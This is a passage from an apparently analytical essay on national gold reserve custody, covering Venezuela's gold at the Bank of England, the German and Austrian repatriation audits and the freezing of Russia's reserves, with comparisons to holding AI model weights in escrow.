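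The courts never decided who actually controlled Venezuela. The Guaidó Board conceded that Maduro's government had at least some effective control, but argued that this was irrelevant to the questions before the court. In most disputes about a foreign government, it would have mattered a great deal. Since 1980 Britain has generally recognised states, not governments, partly because people had mistaken recognition for approval. When Britain has made no statement about a government, English judges have to work out for themselves who is governing. A minister called the recognition of Guaidó a "case specific exception" to the 1980 policy.

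The Supreme Court's approach has some merit, because a custodian facing two sets of instructions needs a definite answer, and judges in London are badly placed to investigate who controls a country in turmoil. But the result is uncomfortable for anyone who keeps assets in London. A statement by the foreign secretary about who was president kept the people running Venezuela's central bank from using the gold, much as confiscation or a freeze would have done, and they could not persuade a court to question the statement.

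### After Guaidó

Guaidó's interim government ended on 5 January 2023, and Britain withdrew its recognition of him without recognising Maduro, according to Linklaters' *Acts by Guaidó during his interim Venezuelan presidency*. The Maduro Board's appeal was still under way, and the withdrawal raised the question of whether Guaidó's appointments were still valid.

In June 2023 the Court of Appeal held that what Guaidó did while Britain recognised him as president remained the act of a foreign state, even after Britain stopped recognising him. As Macfarlanes' *Court of Appeal upholds application of one voice principle* (2023) explains, a change in the government's position does not apply backwards. The court also refused to recognise the Venezuelan rulings, because they conflicted with the position Britain had taken at the time. Without this rule, a custodian that had obeyed the officials Britain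 then recognised could find years later that they had lacked authority.

Britain now recognised neither Maduro nor Guaidó, and Linklaters concluded that the Commercial Court would have to determine where the case went next. Under the Supreme Court's reasoning, a court with no statement of recognition to follow must decide for itself who is governing. That would seem to favour the authorities in Caracas, who had argued all along that they ran the country. But they still needed a court order to get the gold, which stayed in London.

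### The agreement of December 2026

US forces captured Maduro in January 2026, and his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president. Maduro had been central to the dispute, but his removal did not settle which board could instruct the Bank of England. Rodríguez belonged to the same government, and the board in Caracas still had no English court order in its favour.

Two earthquakes that struck Venezuela on 24 June did more to bring the two sides together. The death toll had reached 3,811 by early July, according to *Venezuela Asks Britain for $1.95bn of Gold Buried Under London* (Lopez, 2026). Rodríguez wrote to King Charles asking for the gold. In August her government and opposition representatives from the National Assembly elected in 2015, the body that Guaidó had led, agreed to seek it together and spend it on reconstruction. Rodríguez was still impatient in October, saying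 "Enough with the excuses" in a speech reported in the Jamaica Observer's *Venezuelan leader demands Bank of England return gold* (2026).

On 7 December the two sides told a visiting British minister, Chris Elmore, that they had agreed to recognise the central bank's current board in Caracas as the only authority over the gold and had formally notified the court in London. Bastidas (2026) reported this for Venezuelan state radio in *Venezuela y Reino Unido respaldan al BCV por oro en Londres*. The headline announces an agreement between Venezuela and Britain, but the article describes one among Venezuelans. Elmore called the gold a legal matter, and Britain maintained that only a court decision could release it, according to La República's *Ministro británico afirma que el oro de Venezuela depositado en el Banco* (2026). MercoPress' *Venezuela presses London over gold held at the Bank of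 England* (2026) reports that the British embassy repeated that the Bank of England could not act without a new court order that "clearly establishes who has legal authority".

By 8 December 2026 no one yet had the power to withdraw the gold, but the year's events had removed much of the conflict that kept it in the vault. A court will find it far easier to name the proper board if the two sides no longer disagree, although it may want to know whether the opposition delegates can speak for everyone who backed the rival board. If the court accepts the agreement, the Bank of England will be able to follow the Caracas board's instructions without fearing a second claim.

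### Who can give the order to release a copy

Chávez was right that gold in foreign vaults was exposed to foreign politics. If all 211 tonnes had still been abroad in 2019, Maduro's government might have lost access to far more than 31 tonnes. But bringing the gold home exposed it to Venezuela's own government when the legislature could not hold that government to account. A depositor choosing between storing gold at home and abroad should therefore consider how much it trusts its own future rulers as well as the custodian's country.

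A government that keeps an AI model's weights on its own territory takes on the domestic risk in a form that is harder to detect. Selling gold reduces the reserve and eventually shows up in the statistics, but running a model leaves the weights unchanged. A government could use its copy for purposes that the developer or its own parliament had forbidden, and checking the file, as auditors usually check gold by counting what is in the vault, would not reveal the misuse. An auditor would have to monitor the computers that run the model.

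A custodian holding a copy of the weights abroad may find it hard to decide whose instructions to follow. An AI developer is usually a company, and its directors are normally easy to identify. This would be harder if the developer's government took over the company and replaced its management. The old directors might tell the custodian to release the weights while the new ones told it not to. The custodian would then be in the Bank of England's position, and the outcome could depend on whether the host country recognised the takeover.

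Using several custodians would not necessarily solve this, because their governments may disagree. Russia continued to treat Maduro as president after Britain recognised Guaidó. If Venezuela had kept equal amounts of gold in London and Moscow, Maduro and Guaidó might each have ended up controlling half. With copies of model weights, each side could end up with a complete working model. A depositor who mainly fears losing access may accept that risk more readily than one who mainly fears the wrong people getting the model.

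An arbitration clause is not enough either, as Deutsche Bank found, because arbitrators need to know who represents each party before they can hear the case. A more promising approach is to write the conditions for release into the deposit agreement, so that the custodian does not have to wait for the depositor's instruction. For example, the agreement could require release once foreign users had been without access for a fixed number of days, and name an independent body to confirm that they had. The host government could still forbid the release, but the custodian would not have to spend years finding out who was entitled to ask for it.

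## Germany and Austria since 2012: storage plans that followed an audit

Chávez distrusted the governments that stored Venezuela's gold. The argument in Germany a year later was about whether the Bundesbank had ever checked that its gold abroad was there. Germany owned 3,396 tonnes at the end of 2011, the largest national reserve after that of the United States. Only about 30% of it was in the country, according to DW's *Tracing treasures* (2012). The rest was in New York, London and Paris.

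### An audit of the gold abroad

Peter Gauweiler, a member of the German parliament, had asked parliamentary questions about how the Bundesbank counted this gold. The government stayed out of the matter. Kampeter (2012), answering for it in March, said that the Bundesbank takes no government instructions on managing its reserves. But the Federal Court of Auditors, which examines the Bundesbank's accounts and reports to parliament, carried out a special audit of the gold. Gauweiler also sent the court an opinion by Jörg Baetge, a specialist in accounting law.

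The auditors found that the Bundesbank had relied entirely on records and had never sent anyone to "physically register, assay and weigh" the bars abroad, according to The Local, an English-language news site. The auditors wanted a regular inventory. They also wanted the Bundesbank to bring 150 tonnes to Germany over three years as a test, according to *Bundesbank slashed London gold holdings* (2012), a newspaper report.

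The auditors reported no missing gold, but they objected that the Bundesbank had no means of its own to notice if some was missing. According to Gauweiler (2013), in *MdB Dr. Gauweiler zur morgigen Pressekonferenz der Bundesbank in Sachen Gold*, they also objected to how much of the gold was abroad. Gauweiler had prompted the audit, so he was not a neutral source. He also complained that the Bundesbank had blacked out large parts of the report before publication, although the auditors saw no business secrets in it that needed protection.

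### The Bundesbank's reply

The Bundesbank defended its method in a public statement. The three custodians confirmed every year how many ounces they held for Germany, and the Bundesbank entered these figures in its books. It argued that this complied with German accounting rules, as the country's institute of public auditors had explicitly confirmed, and that its records traced the holdings back over decades. It added that outside accountants had always approved its annual accounts without reservation, and that the Federal Court of Auditors had examined the accounts since 2002 without ever finding fault. It also said that central banks did not normally carry out the kind of inventory the court was now asking for.

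The Bundesbank also argued that the need for checks depends partly on who stores the asset, and it called the integrity, reputation and security of its custodians "beyond reproach". It said the bars would remain German property if a custodian became insolvent, that central bank immunity protected them from seizure, and that nobody could confuse them with another depositor's bars.

The argument from reputation is a good one. The New York Fed and the Bank of England store gold for dozens of countries. They would gain little by misstating one country's holding, and a single exposed lie could drive away all their depositors. Counting every bar would also have been a large job to guard against a risk that most central bankers considered remote.

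The rest of the reply is weaker, because much of it doesn't address the auditors' point about evidence, which was correct. Ownership and immunity protect existing bars but don't help anyone verify that the bars exist. The long run of approved accounts adds little, since the accountants had relied on the same yearly confirmations. A custodian that made a mistake decades earlier could have repeated it in good faith every year.

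The Bundesbank said it would follow the auditors' suggestions wherever possible, though it did not concede the point. It said it would have part of the gold examined, which might involve moving some of it.

### The plan of January 2013

In January 2013 the Bundesbank announced that it would have half of its gold in Frankfurt by 2020. It said the reserve was meant to build trust and confidence at home and to be exchangeable for foreign currency at short notice in a gold trading centre abroad. The table shows the planned shares and what the Bundesbank held in each place after the last transfer in 2017.

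| Place | Share at end of 2012 | Planned share for 2020 | Holding after the transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | 31% | 50% | 1,710 t (50.6%) |
| New York | 45% | 37% | 1,236 t (36.6%) |
| London | 13% | 13% | 432 t (12.8%) |
| Paris | 11% | 0% | none |

The first purpose required more gold in Frankfurt, where the Bundesbank could count it at any time, and the second required gold in New York and London. Gold in Paris served neither purpose. Germany could once have exchanged it there for another international currency, but France now used the euro too. By then the Bundesbank also had room in its own vaults.

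More than half of the gold Germany brought home came from Paris, although public suspicion had centred on New York. Germany withdrew all of its gold from Paris and about a fifth of its gold from New York.

The two purposes compete, because a bar in Frankfurt can't also be in New York. (Copies of AI weights wouldn't compete this way, although a copy is useful only where there are computers to run it.) Neither purpose explains keeping exactly half the gold in Frankfurt. That share looks like a compromise between the Bundesbank and critics such as Gauweiler, who wanted at least most of the gold held abroad moved to Frankfurt.

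The argument for keeping gold near a market is that it can be sold quickly. If the Bundesbank needed dollars within days, it could sell its bars in London without moving them. It would have to arrange guards, insurance and aircraft before selling bars from Frankfurt there, and a buyer who knew it was in a hurry might offer less. Austria's central bank, the OeNB, makes the same argument in *Gold reserves*, saying that gold is only really usable in a crisis if it is in an international trading centre.

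How much this is worth depends on how likely such an emergency is. The OeNB notes that the euro reduced the need to use gold to smooth exchange rates between European currencies. Germany is much less likely than Venezuela to run short of foreign currency. But Germany holds its reserve for unlikely events, so it makes sense to keep some of the gold where it could be sold quickly.

### Five tonnes from New York

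The transfers took five years, according to the Bundesbank, and finished about three years early:

| Year | From Paris | From New York | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 32 t | 5 t | 37 t |
| 2014 | 35 t | 85 t | 120 t |
| 2015 | 111 t | 99 t | 210 t |
| 2016 | 105 t | 111 t | 216 t |
| 2017 | 91 t | none | 91 t |
| Total | 374 t | 300 t | 674 t |

The first year hurt the Bundesbank's public image. Some people already believed that the gold in New York did not exist, or that the bars abroad had cores of tungsten, a much cheaper metal. The banking journal Kreditwesen described these theories early in 2013, in *Goldiger Castor-Transport*. Only five tonnes, or about 400 bars, then arrived from New York that year, whereas Venezuela had flown home 160 tonnes in less than ten weeks. In Gold We Trust, an investment firm's report series, argues that the slow pace increased distrust of the New York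 Fed.

The Bundesbank blamed the preparations, which it said involved long and detailed agreements and contracts. Some of the bars from New York also fell short of London Good Delivery, the standard that London's market now requires. The Bundesbank had European smelters melt and recast these bars while independent experts watched. The Bank for International Settlements, which provides banking services to central banks, helped with the operation.

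The later deliveries support this explanation. New York sent 85 tonnes in the second year and had delivered all 300 by the end of 2016, a year before Paris finished. If slow delivery meant that gold was missing, Paris should have been more suspect than New York by 2017. The Bundesbank (2015) checked the bars against its own lists when the bars left the foreign vaults, examined them again in Frankfurt, and found nothing wrong with their authenticity, fineness or weight.

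No evidence supports the theory that the New York Fed had lent the bars out and used the delay to buy replacements. It would be true only if the Bundesbank's staff had overlooked the replacements or kept quiet about them. But recasting made the theory harder to disprove, because outsiders could no longer compare the original bars with old records. The Bundesbank would have done much better to say in January 2013 that little would arrive from New York in the first year.

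### Austria's gold in one English vault

The Bundesbank had invited the press to discuss its gold on 16 January 2013. The next day the OeNB (2013) announced that it had carefully reviewed its own storage arrangements and would not change them. Austria had 280 tonnes, with 80% in Britain, 17% in Austria and 3% in Switzerland.

Austria's court of audit, the Rechnungshof, was less satisfied. In February 2015 it reported that the OeNB had kept 178 of its 218 tonnes of physical gold, or 82%, in one English vault at the end of 2013 (Rechnungshof 2015). This share was slightly higher than the OeNB's figure because the auditors left out gold that banks and others owed to Austria. None of the four other European central banks they looked at was as exposed to a single custodian.

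The concentration had grown as a side effect of the OeNB's decision to let its gold loans run out. In 2009 more than half of Austria's gold consisted of claims, chiefly on commercial banks that had borrowed it and paid interest. When the interest on such loans fell close to zero or below, the OeNB stopped renewing them and put the returned bars in England, where the amount rose from 75 tonnes to 178 in four years. This reduced its exposure to a borrower's bankruptcy but made it more dependent on one vault.

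In January 2014 the OeNB exchanged a claim on a Swiss institution for 14.3 tonnes of its own gold bars. This gave it a second storage partner, but the Swiss institution kept the bars in the same English vault. A developer that gave copies of its AI weights to escrow agents in two countries could make the same mistake if both agents rented their machines from one cloud company. The OeNB had also signed a contract to store up to 50 tonnes at a separate Swiss vault, but building work there limited it to about seven tonnes until early 2019.

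The Rechnungshof also read the storage contracts and found that none of the four with foreign custodians gave the OeNB a right to enter the vault. The English contract did not mention the custodian's duty of care and had no explicit rules on who owned the bars or how the custodian should weigh and check them on arrival. General law partly made up for this, since Britain treated the gold as Austrian state property, immune from its courts.

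The OeNB's best argument for keeping gold in London was the city's gold market. Early in 2014 it began to study whether to keep more gold in Austria, but it dropped the idea because nobody could trade large amounts there. The auditors thought it had given up too soon, without finding out what transport from England would cost. They did not dispute that a central bank may need gold in a trading centre, but London was not the only one, and the OeNB had no target for reducing its holding there.

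On 28 May 2015 the OeNB (2015) announced a new split of its gold for 2020, with 50% in Austria, 30% in London and 20% in Switzerland. It said this resulted from a regular review that had also considered the auditors' recommendations. An answer to the Austrian Parliament (2015) that July repeats the figures and the explanation.

The Rechnungshof's *Oesterreichische Nationalbank* (2018) sets out the new policy's criteria for choosing custodians. The OeNB would store gold only in countries with stable democratic and economic structures and strong legal protection for foreign central banks' property. It wanted vaults near an international market, and foreign storage in at least two countries. It had considered several kinds of crisis, including wars, environmental disasters and economic policy developments within Europe.

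The Rechnungshof gives slightly different targets for the same plan, with 47% of the physical gold in Austria, 32% in England and 21% in Switzerland. The figures differ because Austria's half includes 15.6 tonnes on loan to the Austrian Mint, a company that the OeNB owns, and the auditors again counted only bars.

The domestic part of the plan succeeded. England's share of the physical gold fell from 85% at the end of 2014 to 74% two years later, and by the summer of 2018 the OeNB had 140 tonnes in Austria, including 90 brought back from abroad. The Swiss part stalled, and in January 2026 the OeNB still described it as postponed because of organisational and logistical obstacles. *Why Austria's Monetary Gold Transfer to Switzerland Is Delayed*, an article by the dealer Gainesville Coins, attributes the delay to late renovation work at the Swiss central bank's vault.

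Austria may now have reduced its dependence on London by storing some of its gold in Paris. BullionStar's *Austria Gold Reserves*, also a dealer's page, lists the foreign holdings as 84 tonnes in London, 50 in Paris and seven in Switzerland, and credits the OeNB for the figures. Germany removed its gold from Paris because France also uses the euro, and storing gold there would not give Austria a market in another currency area either.

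### How to check bars in someone else's vault

A central bank that is allowed into the vault still needs to know how to detect fake bars. Counterfeiters usually coat a core of cheaper metal with gold. Tungsten is popular because it is almost exactly as dense as gold, so a fake bar can have the right size and weight. X-ray fluorescence measures the composition of the metal near the surface and can miss the core. Ultrasound can detect a tungsten core because sound travels faster through tungsten than through gold. Melting the bar is the most thorough test and leaves no doubt, since gold melts at about 1,060°C and tungsten only above 3,400°C. The Bundesbank had roughly 50 tonnes of gold from New York melted and recast in 2014.

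The OeNB used precision scales, ultrasound and X-rays to test every bar it brought home, but in England it had to rely on a sample. On 22 and 23 May 2014 its staff compared the markings on 300 bars with their list, then weighed 60 bars and examined them with ultrasound. According to The Local, Governor Ewald Nowotny had accepted the need for such checks, saying that "any grocery store is obliged to do inventory once a year". A board member and a senior official had visited in 2011, but they kept such poor records that the auditors could not tell what they had checked.

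A sample of 60 bars can reveal a large fraud, even in a vault with roughly 14,000 Austrian bars. If a fraction *f* of the bars is fake, the chance that a random sample of *n* bars contains at least one fake is about 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. If one bar in twenty is fake, a sample of 60 would include a fake about 95% of the time. If one in a hundred is fake, the chance drops to about 45%, and inspectors would need to test around 300 bars to get back to 95%. These figures assume that the sample is random and that the custodian cannot swap the bars before showing them.

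The OeNB inspected its gold in England again in 2016, and since January 2017 its contract has let it do so about once a year, according to the Rechnungshof. The New York Fed also allows inspections by agreement. In Gold We Trust claims that the New York Fed and the Bank of England prohibit physical audits, which would leave repatriation as the only way to check the gold. The Austrian inspections show that this is wrong for London if the English vault is the Bank of England's, as BullionStar states.

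Bringing gold home does not guarantee careful checks either. The Rechnungshof read the OeNB's reports on 16 inspections between 2014 and 2016 and found the two from England more detailed. Most of the reports on vaults in Austria were brief, and some did not record how many bars the inspectors had sampled. The OeNB promised to bring the Austrian reports up to the standard of the foreign ones.

The Bundesbank has published a full list of its gold bars since 2015, according to BullionStar, while Austria, France, Italy and the Netherlands have not. The list commits the Bundesbank to specific bars, so an inspector can later ask to see any of them. It could also reveal whether a custodian had assigned one bar to two depositors, but only if the other depositor also published a list. A file of AI weights is easier to check than a vault because altering the file changes its short digital fingerprint,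 but someone still has to compute the fingerprint from the custodian's copy.

### The 1,236 tonnes still in New York

Germany has not announced another move since 2017. According to wallstreetONLINE's *Deutschland lagert die Hälfte seines Goldes im Ausland* (2026), it still had 1,236 tonnes in New York in October 2026, then worth about $165 billion. Critics now mostly ask whether the US government would let Germany have the gold, rather than whether it is there, as they did in 2012.

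Michael Jäger, head of a European taxpayers' association, called for the return of Germany's gold from the United States in January 2026, while the United States was demanding control of Greenland. He argued that President Trump was unpredictable and looking for revenue, and that the Bundesbank might lose access to its gold. Markus Ferber, a German member of the European Parliament, had raised a similar fear the previous summer, but he asked for Bundesbank officials to inspect the gold and count the bars in person. FXStreet's *German officials renew calls to bring gold home* (2026) quotes both men. Inspections would show whether the gold was there but would not protect it from a freeze.

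Stroborn, who presented the Bundesbank's case at a precious-metals event in 2026, still emphasised the reliability of its international partners, according to Sixbid's *Between Geopolitics and Digital Twins*. But the Bundesbank's president, Joachim Nagel, had told the American Chamber of Commerce in Frankfurt that February that Germany could rely less than before on transatlantic cooperation, according to the Bundesbank's *Interview with Goslarsche Zeitung*.

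Nagel came close to the critics' argument in October, at a gold industry conference in Sorrento. Kitco News (2026) paraphrased him as saying that sanctions can freeze foreign securities and deposits, while physical gold at home does not face the same risk. He was explaining why central banks want gold in their reserves, and Kitco does not report that he proposed moving any. But the US government could freeze German bars in New York just as it could freeze a German deposit there. By Nagel's reasoning, the half of Germany's gold that is abroad lacks one of the main advantages of owning gold.

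Germany has several reasons to leave its remaining New York gold where it is. The United States has never blocked Germany's access to it, and New York delivered all 300 tonnes that Germany asked for. If the Bundesbank brought the rest of that gold home, Frankfurt would hold 87% of the reserve, about as large a share as Austria once had in England. A sudden withdrawal might also worsen relations with the United States, which Germany still depends on for its defence.

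The market argument, however, supports keeping gold abroad, but not specifically in New York. London has the deeper market, and a seller can get dollars there too. The Dutch central bank drew this conclusion in September 2026 when it withdrew 86 tonnes from the United States and Canada, as ntv's *Niederlande holen Teile der Goldreserven aus den USA und Kanada nach Europa* (2026) reports. Moving all of Germany's New York gold to London would put 49% of the reserve there, and London can have problems too, as the queues at the Bank of England in early 2025 showed. Moving only part of it would reduce the exposure to Washington without concentrating so much gold in London.

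Germany could not easily wait for a crisis before deciding whether to move its remaining gold out of New York. The most it moved from there in one year was 111 tonnes, in 2016, and at that rate the rest would take about eleven years. Even at Venezuela's pace it would take almost a year and a half, and the US government could stop the shipments at any point.

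## Russia since 2022: several custodians refuse together

Moving German gold from New York to London would help if Washington blocked access and London did not. Russia had made a similar bet with its foreign currency, selling dollars and buying more euros and yuan, partly in case its relations with the West broke down. When it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the EU, Britain, Japan and others froze the reserves it held with them within days of each other. Russia could still use its gold, all of which was at home, and its yuan.

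### Two cushions

Governor Elvira Nabiullina told parliament that Russia's central bank had been building "two safety cushions" since 2014 (Bank of Russia, 2022). One was for a financial crisis, when Russians would want dollars and euros. The other was for a geopolitical crisis, when Russia might lose access to most reserve currencies.

The second cushion consisted mainly of gold and yuan. The Bank of Russia converted a large part of its dollars into yuan in 2018, according to BOFIT (2022), a research institute of Finland's central bank. By mid-2021 the yuan made up 13.1% of its reserves, compared with an average of 2.6% for central banks. Russia then held about a quarter of central banks' yuan worldwide.

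Shortly before the invasion, the Bank of Russia had reserves of $612.9 billion, according to its annual report for 2021 (*Годовой отчет за 2021 год*). These included 2,248 tonnes of gold, all of it in Russia.

| Asset | Share, 1 January 2021 | Share, 1 January 2022 | Approximate value, 1 January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euros | 29.2% | 33.9% | $208 billion |
| Gold | 23.3% | 21.5% | $132 billion |
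| Yuan | 12.8% | 17.1% | $105 billion |
| US dollars | 21.2% | 10.9% | $67 billion |
| Sterling | 6.3% | 6.2% | $38 billion |
| Other, mainly yen and Canadian dollars | 7.2% | 10.4% | $64 billion |

This mix slightly reduced Russia's returns. Its euros lost 0.54% in the year to June 2021, while its dollars earned 0.12%, according to a Bank of Russia (2022) report on its asset management. The euros were a cheap hedge against the United States acting alone, but they offered no protection if the EU joined in. Russia also had to split its reserves between the two cushions. The first had to be in currencies that Russia could easily spend in a financial crisis, and Western governments could block most of those.

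### What the freeze reached

Russian officials said sanctions had frozen about half of the country's reserves, which they put at $642 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Russia Added Yuan, Euro to Reserves Before War, Cut Dollar Share*. This total is for a later date than the annual report's, and the central bank calculates the two differently. Central bank immunity gave little protection because governments had ordered the freeze.

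The annual report sorts Russia's assets by the country of the government, bank or company that owed Russia the money. Germany accounted for 15.7% of the reserves, France 9.9%, Japan 9.3%, the United States 6.4%, Britain 5.1%, Canada 2.7% and Austria 2.5%. All seven countries joined the freeze, and together they accounted for 51.6% of the reserves, or about $316 billion. If only Germany had blocked access, Russia would have lost the use of less than a sixth of its reserves.

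This was a joint refusal, in which several custodians refuse at the same time for the same reason. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it gave all the Western governments the same reason to act, so spreading Russia's reserves over more of these countries would have made little difference. In 1940, by contrast, France surrendered Belgium's gold because Germany had defeated France, but Germany had no such power over London or New York, so Belgium could still use the gold it had there.

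Russia's assets were also less spread out than the list of countries suggests. Global Sanctions' *Russian Central Bank begins EU Court challenge to regulation freezing its assets* (2026) notes that most of those in the EU were at Euroclear in Belgium. Euroclear is a securities depository, a company that keeps bonds and shares for banks and other investors, records who owns them and collects the payments. It holds about €200 billion of Russian money, equivalent to more than a third of Russia's pre-war reserves. The annual report's breakdown does not list Belgium separately, because it counts a German bond as German wherever the owner keeps it. Austria had a similar problem when its second storage partner kept the gold in the same English vault as the first. But moving some of Russia's bonds from Brussels to Frankfurt or Paris would not have helped, because EU sanctions applied there too.

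The freeze did not reach Russia's gold and claims on China, which made up 38.3% of the reserves, or about $235 billion. The central bank argued that it could not have protected its dollars and euros in the same way. According to Interfax's *CBR has taken no gold out of Russia*, the bank explained in March 2022 that electronic money in a foreign currency always sits in accounts at foreign banks, so foreign governments can freeze it. A country that wants to spend euros electronically needs an account that European governments can reach.

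### Gold that is safe but harder to sell

Foreign governments could not block access to gold stored in Russia, but they could discourage people from buying it. In March 2022 the US Treasury warned that gold transactions with the Bank of Russia could fall under US sanctions. The LBMA suspended Russia's refiners from its Good Delivery list that month, so the London market stopped accepting their new bars. Later that year the United States, Britain and the EU banned new imports of Russian gold.

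Russia could still sell to buyers in countries that had not joined the sanctions, such as China. But a seller with fewer possible buyers usually gets a lower price, and some buyers would worry about American penalties. Melting down and recasting the bars, as Germany did with Belgium's gold, would hide their origin, but selling hundreds of tonnes unnoticed would be hard. Russia had avoided the risk of a foreign custodian refusing to release its gold, but it had lost easy access to the world's main gold market.

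The gold was still very useful to own because its price rose sharply. By 1 January 2026 it was worth $326.5 billion and made up 43% of Russia's official reserves. Its value had risen by roughly $190 billion since the invasion, nearly as much as the sum stuck at Euroclear. But this gain was on paper, and Russia would need willing buyers to turn it into foreign currency.

Russia's official reserve figures also overstate what it can spend. Interfax (2023) gives a total of $574 billion for March 2023, only 8.9% less than just before the invasion. Much of that total was frozen assets, which the central bank could no longer freely manage and which fail the IMF's test for reserves.

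In 2018, during tension with the United States, Turkey also moved gold out of a foreign government's reach, bringing it home from the United States and Britain. It sharply reduced the dollar's share of its reserves as well. In *Gold Reserve Relocations*, a Federal Reserve research note quoted by Hoffman (2026), Weiss (2026) uses Russia and Turkey to illustrate why location matters. Weiss argues that gold can help a country get around sanctions only if it is outside the country that imposes them. In practice, worried central banks have chosen to store their gold at home.

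Turkey is a weaker test because the United States did not later freeze Turkey's reserves. Turkey also kept access to foreign buyers, so it could use its gold to defend the lira in 2026. Russia's difficulty in selling gold therefore came mostly from the sanctions and only partly from the distance to London.

A government that kept an AI model's weights at home would not need a buyer for them, because it would want to run the model, not sell it. But it would need enough advanced chips, and foreign governments can restrict chip sales.

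### How the EU made the freeze open-ended

All EU member governments had to agree every six months to renew the original freeze on the Russian central bank's assets, so any one of them could have ended it by voting no. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) removed that possibility on 12 December 2025. Member governments adopted the regulation by majority vote, and it prohibits any transfer of the assets, with no expiry date.

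The ban can end only after Russia stops its war against Ukraine, pays enough reparations for Ukraine to rebuild without economic harm to the EU, and no longer poses a serious risk to the EU's economy. The European Commission, the EU's executive, must review the ban by 31 December 2026 and every year after that. While the ban lasts, EU countries may not enforce any judgment or arbitration award that Russia wins over it.

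The switch to majority voting is legally disputed. The EU normally needs unanimity for sanctions because they are foreign policy. The Council instead relied on Article 122 of one of the EU's founding treaties, which allows majority decisions when the economy is in serious difficulty. It argued that money released to Russia would prolong the war and pay for sabotage and cyberattacks, which would hurt the EU economy. Kreilinger's *Article 122 TFEU* (2025) calls this a "legal workaround". *From Security to Economics* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) goes further and argues that the move breaches the treaties because its main purpose is still foreign policy.

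The Bank of Russia has asked the EU's courts to annul the regulation. It is also pursuing Euroclear in Belgium, where its lawyers asked a Brussels court in November 2026 to send a bailiff and an IT expert to the company's headquarters, according to The Brussels Times' *Russian Central Bank takes Euroclear to court seeking documents* (2026). The lawyers suspect that Euroclear helped EU officials write "miraculous changes" into a European regulation that summer. The changes dealt with legal points the bank had raised. The court will hear arguments in February and March 2027.

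Governments that jointly held copies of an AI model's weights would also have to choose a voting rule. They could require unanimity to withhold a copy, which would make release easier, or unanimity to release one. The EU at first let any member end the freeze, then replaced that rule when the risk of a veto became serious. A depositor should therefore ask how easily the custodians could change the rules during a dispute, as well as what the rules are at the start.

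### What the EU may do with the money

When a frozen bond matures, the borrower repays Euroclear, which cannot pass the cash on to Russia. The Council holds that the Russian central bank does not own this cash, only a claim against Euroclear. So an asset that began much like an earmarked gold bar gradually became more like a bank balance. Gold bars do not mature, so a freeze would not change what their owner has in this way.

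Euroclear earns interest on the cash. Its latest reported income from the frozen assets was €3.6 billion, 6% less than a year earlier, according to Moskva 24's *Euroclear получил 3,6 млрд евро от замороженных российских активов* (2026). Since 2024 the EU has used most of the profits to help Ukraine, but it has not confiscated the underlying assets. In December 2025 the EU agreed to lend Ukraine €90 billion, with the frozen assets as security, according to Verfassungsblog.

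Some governments want to go further and use the assets themselves. Four EU countries renewed a push for this in August 2026. Euronews' *Four EU countries renew push to use Russian assets to support Ukraine* (2026) puts the assets at €210 billion. Blackburn's *EU foreign ministers renew prospect of Russian asset seizure* (2026) reports that foreign ministers accepted in a letter that no member state should have to bear undue financial risk. That was mainly a concern for Belgium. The following month, Euronews' *Could an EU custodian break the long deadlock on the Russian assets?* (2026) discussed moving the assets to an EU custodian to overcome Belgium's objections.

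Euroclear's chief executive, Valérie Urbain, rejected this solution in an interview with the Belgian newspaper Le Soir in November. She said that handing the assets to the EU or to a special body would leave Euroclear with financial and legal risks, according to AiF's *Глава Euroclear предупредила о риске банкротства из-за передачи активов РФ* (2026). If Euroclear gave up the cash and a court later ruled that it still owed Russia the money, it would have to pay twice. The Banque de France and the Bank of England had the same worry, but the Russian assets make up more than 80% of Euroclear's balance sheet. Urbain said that no amount of capital would let Euroclear survive a confiscation or forced transfer, and that Belgian taxpayers might have to help because the Belgian state is a shareholder.

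For now the EU is avoiding the question. *EU ambassador says Russia's frozen assets will stay off the table* (Shandra, 2026) quotes Katarína Mathernová, the EU's ambassador to Ukraine, as saying that bringing the assets into talks on the next long-term budget "would make the discussion impossible". The Commission instead proposed another loan to Ukraine, worth €45 billion. Leaders failed to agree on it at a summit in late November, and *Fractured EU leaves Ukraine hanging as $64b loan talks stall* (Eyal, 2026) reports disputes over who should pay and veto threats from Slovakia, Hungary and the Czech Republic. The leaders hoped for a deal in mid-December. French President Emmanuel Macron wanted one by the end of the year, according to *EU leaders split over budget spending and a $49 billion loan* (Arab News, 2026).

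### Whether the freeze has damaged trust

Urbain also said that international investors had begun to doubt the rule of law in the EU, according to Kommersant's *Глава Euroclear допустила, что бельгийцам придется платить за российские активы* (2026). If that is right, other central banks may take their money out of Europe before they have a dispute of their own. Urbain speaks to many of these investors, but she also runs the company that would suffer most from a confiscation, and Russian newspapers have an interest in repeating her warning.

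The Council replies that it has not taken anything. In its regulation, it describes the ban as temporary, reversible and subject to regular review, and states that the ownership of Russia's assets has not changed. This is a good answer to an accusation of theft, but it is less reassuring to a depositor that needs its reserves in an emergency. Russia has been unable to use the money since 2022, and the reparations condition could keep it frozen long after the fighting stops.

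There is little sign so far of a general move away from Western custody. According to Hoffman, foreign official investors bought nearly $200 billion more US Treasury securities than they sold between 2022 and April 2026, though this concerns American assets and is only weak evidence about Euroclear. Central banks probably bought much more gold in 2022 and have kept up that pace since, and a few, including those of India, France and the Netherlands, have changed where they store it. This suggests that some became more cautious without giving up on Western currencies.

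States that can imagine being in Russia's position probably lose the most trust in their custodians. A government that might fight a neighbour has learned from the freeze that its European and American custodians could all refuse it access to its reserves at the same time, while one that never expects to do so can treat the freeze as irrelevant to it.

### Custodians with different reasons to refuse

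A depositor should therefore worry less about the number of custodians than about what would make each of them refuse. Three vaults in three EU countries offer some protection against a fire, a bankruptcy or a dishonest official, but little more than one vault would against an EU sanctions decision. Even a small chance of such a joint refusal can affect the depositor's overall risk more than adding another custodian would.

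The same custodians may act independently in some kinds of dispute and together in others. If the United States cut off foreign access to an AI model to gain an advantage in trade, European custodians might well want to release their copies. If the country asking for a copy had just invaded its neighbour, they would probably refuse along with the Americans. They might also all refuse if they came to believe the model was dangerous. Some depositors would want them to refuse in those cases, so a joint refusal is not always a failure of the arrangement.

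Russia kept access to part of its currency reserves because China did not join the freeze. A depositor of AI weights could likewise choose a custodian outside its usual alliances, but this would be riskier than holding yuan. A rival government willing to defy the others may also copy the weights, and the depositor could not get that copy back.

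## India, France and the Netherlands, 2023–2026: three ways to move gold

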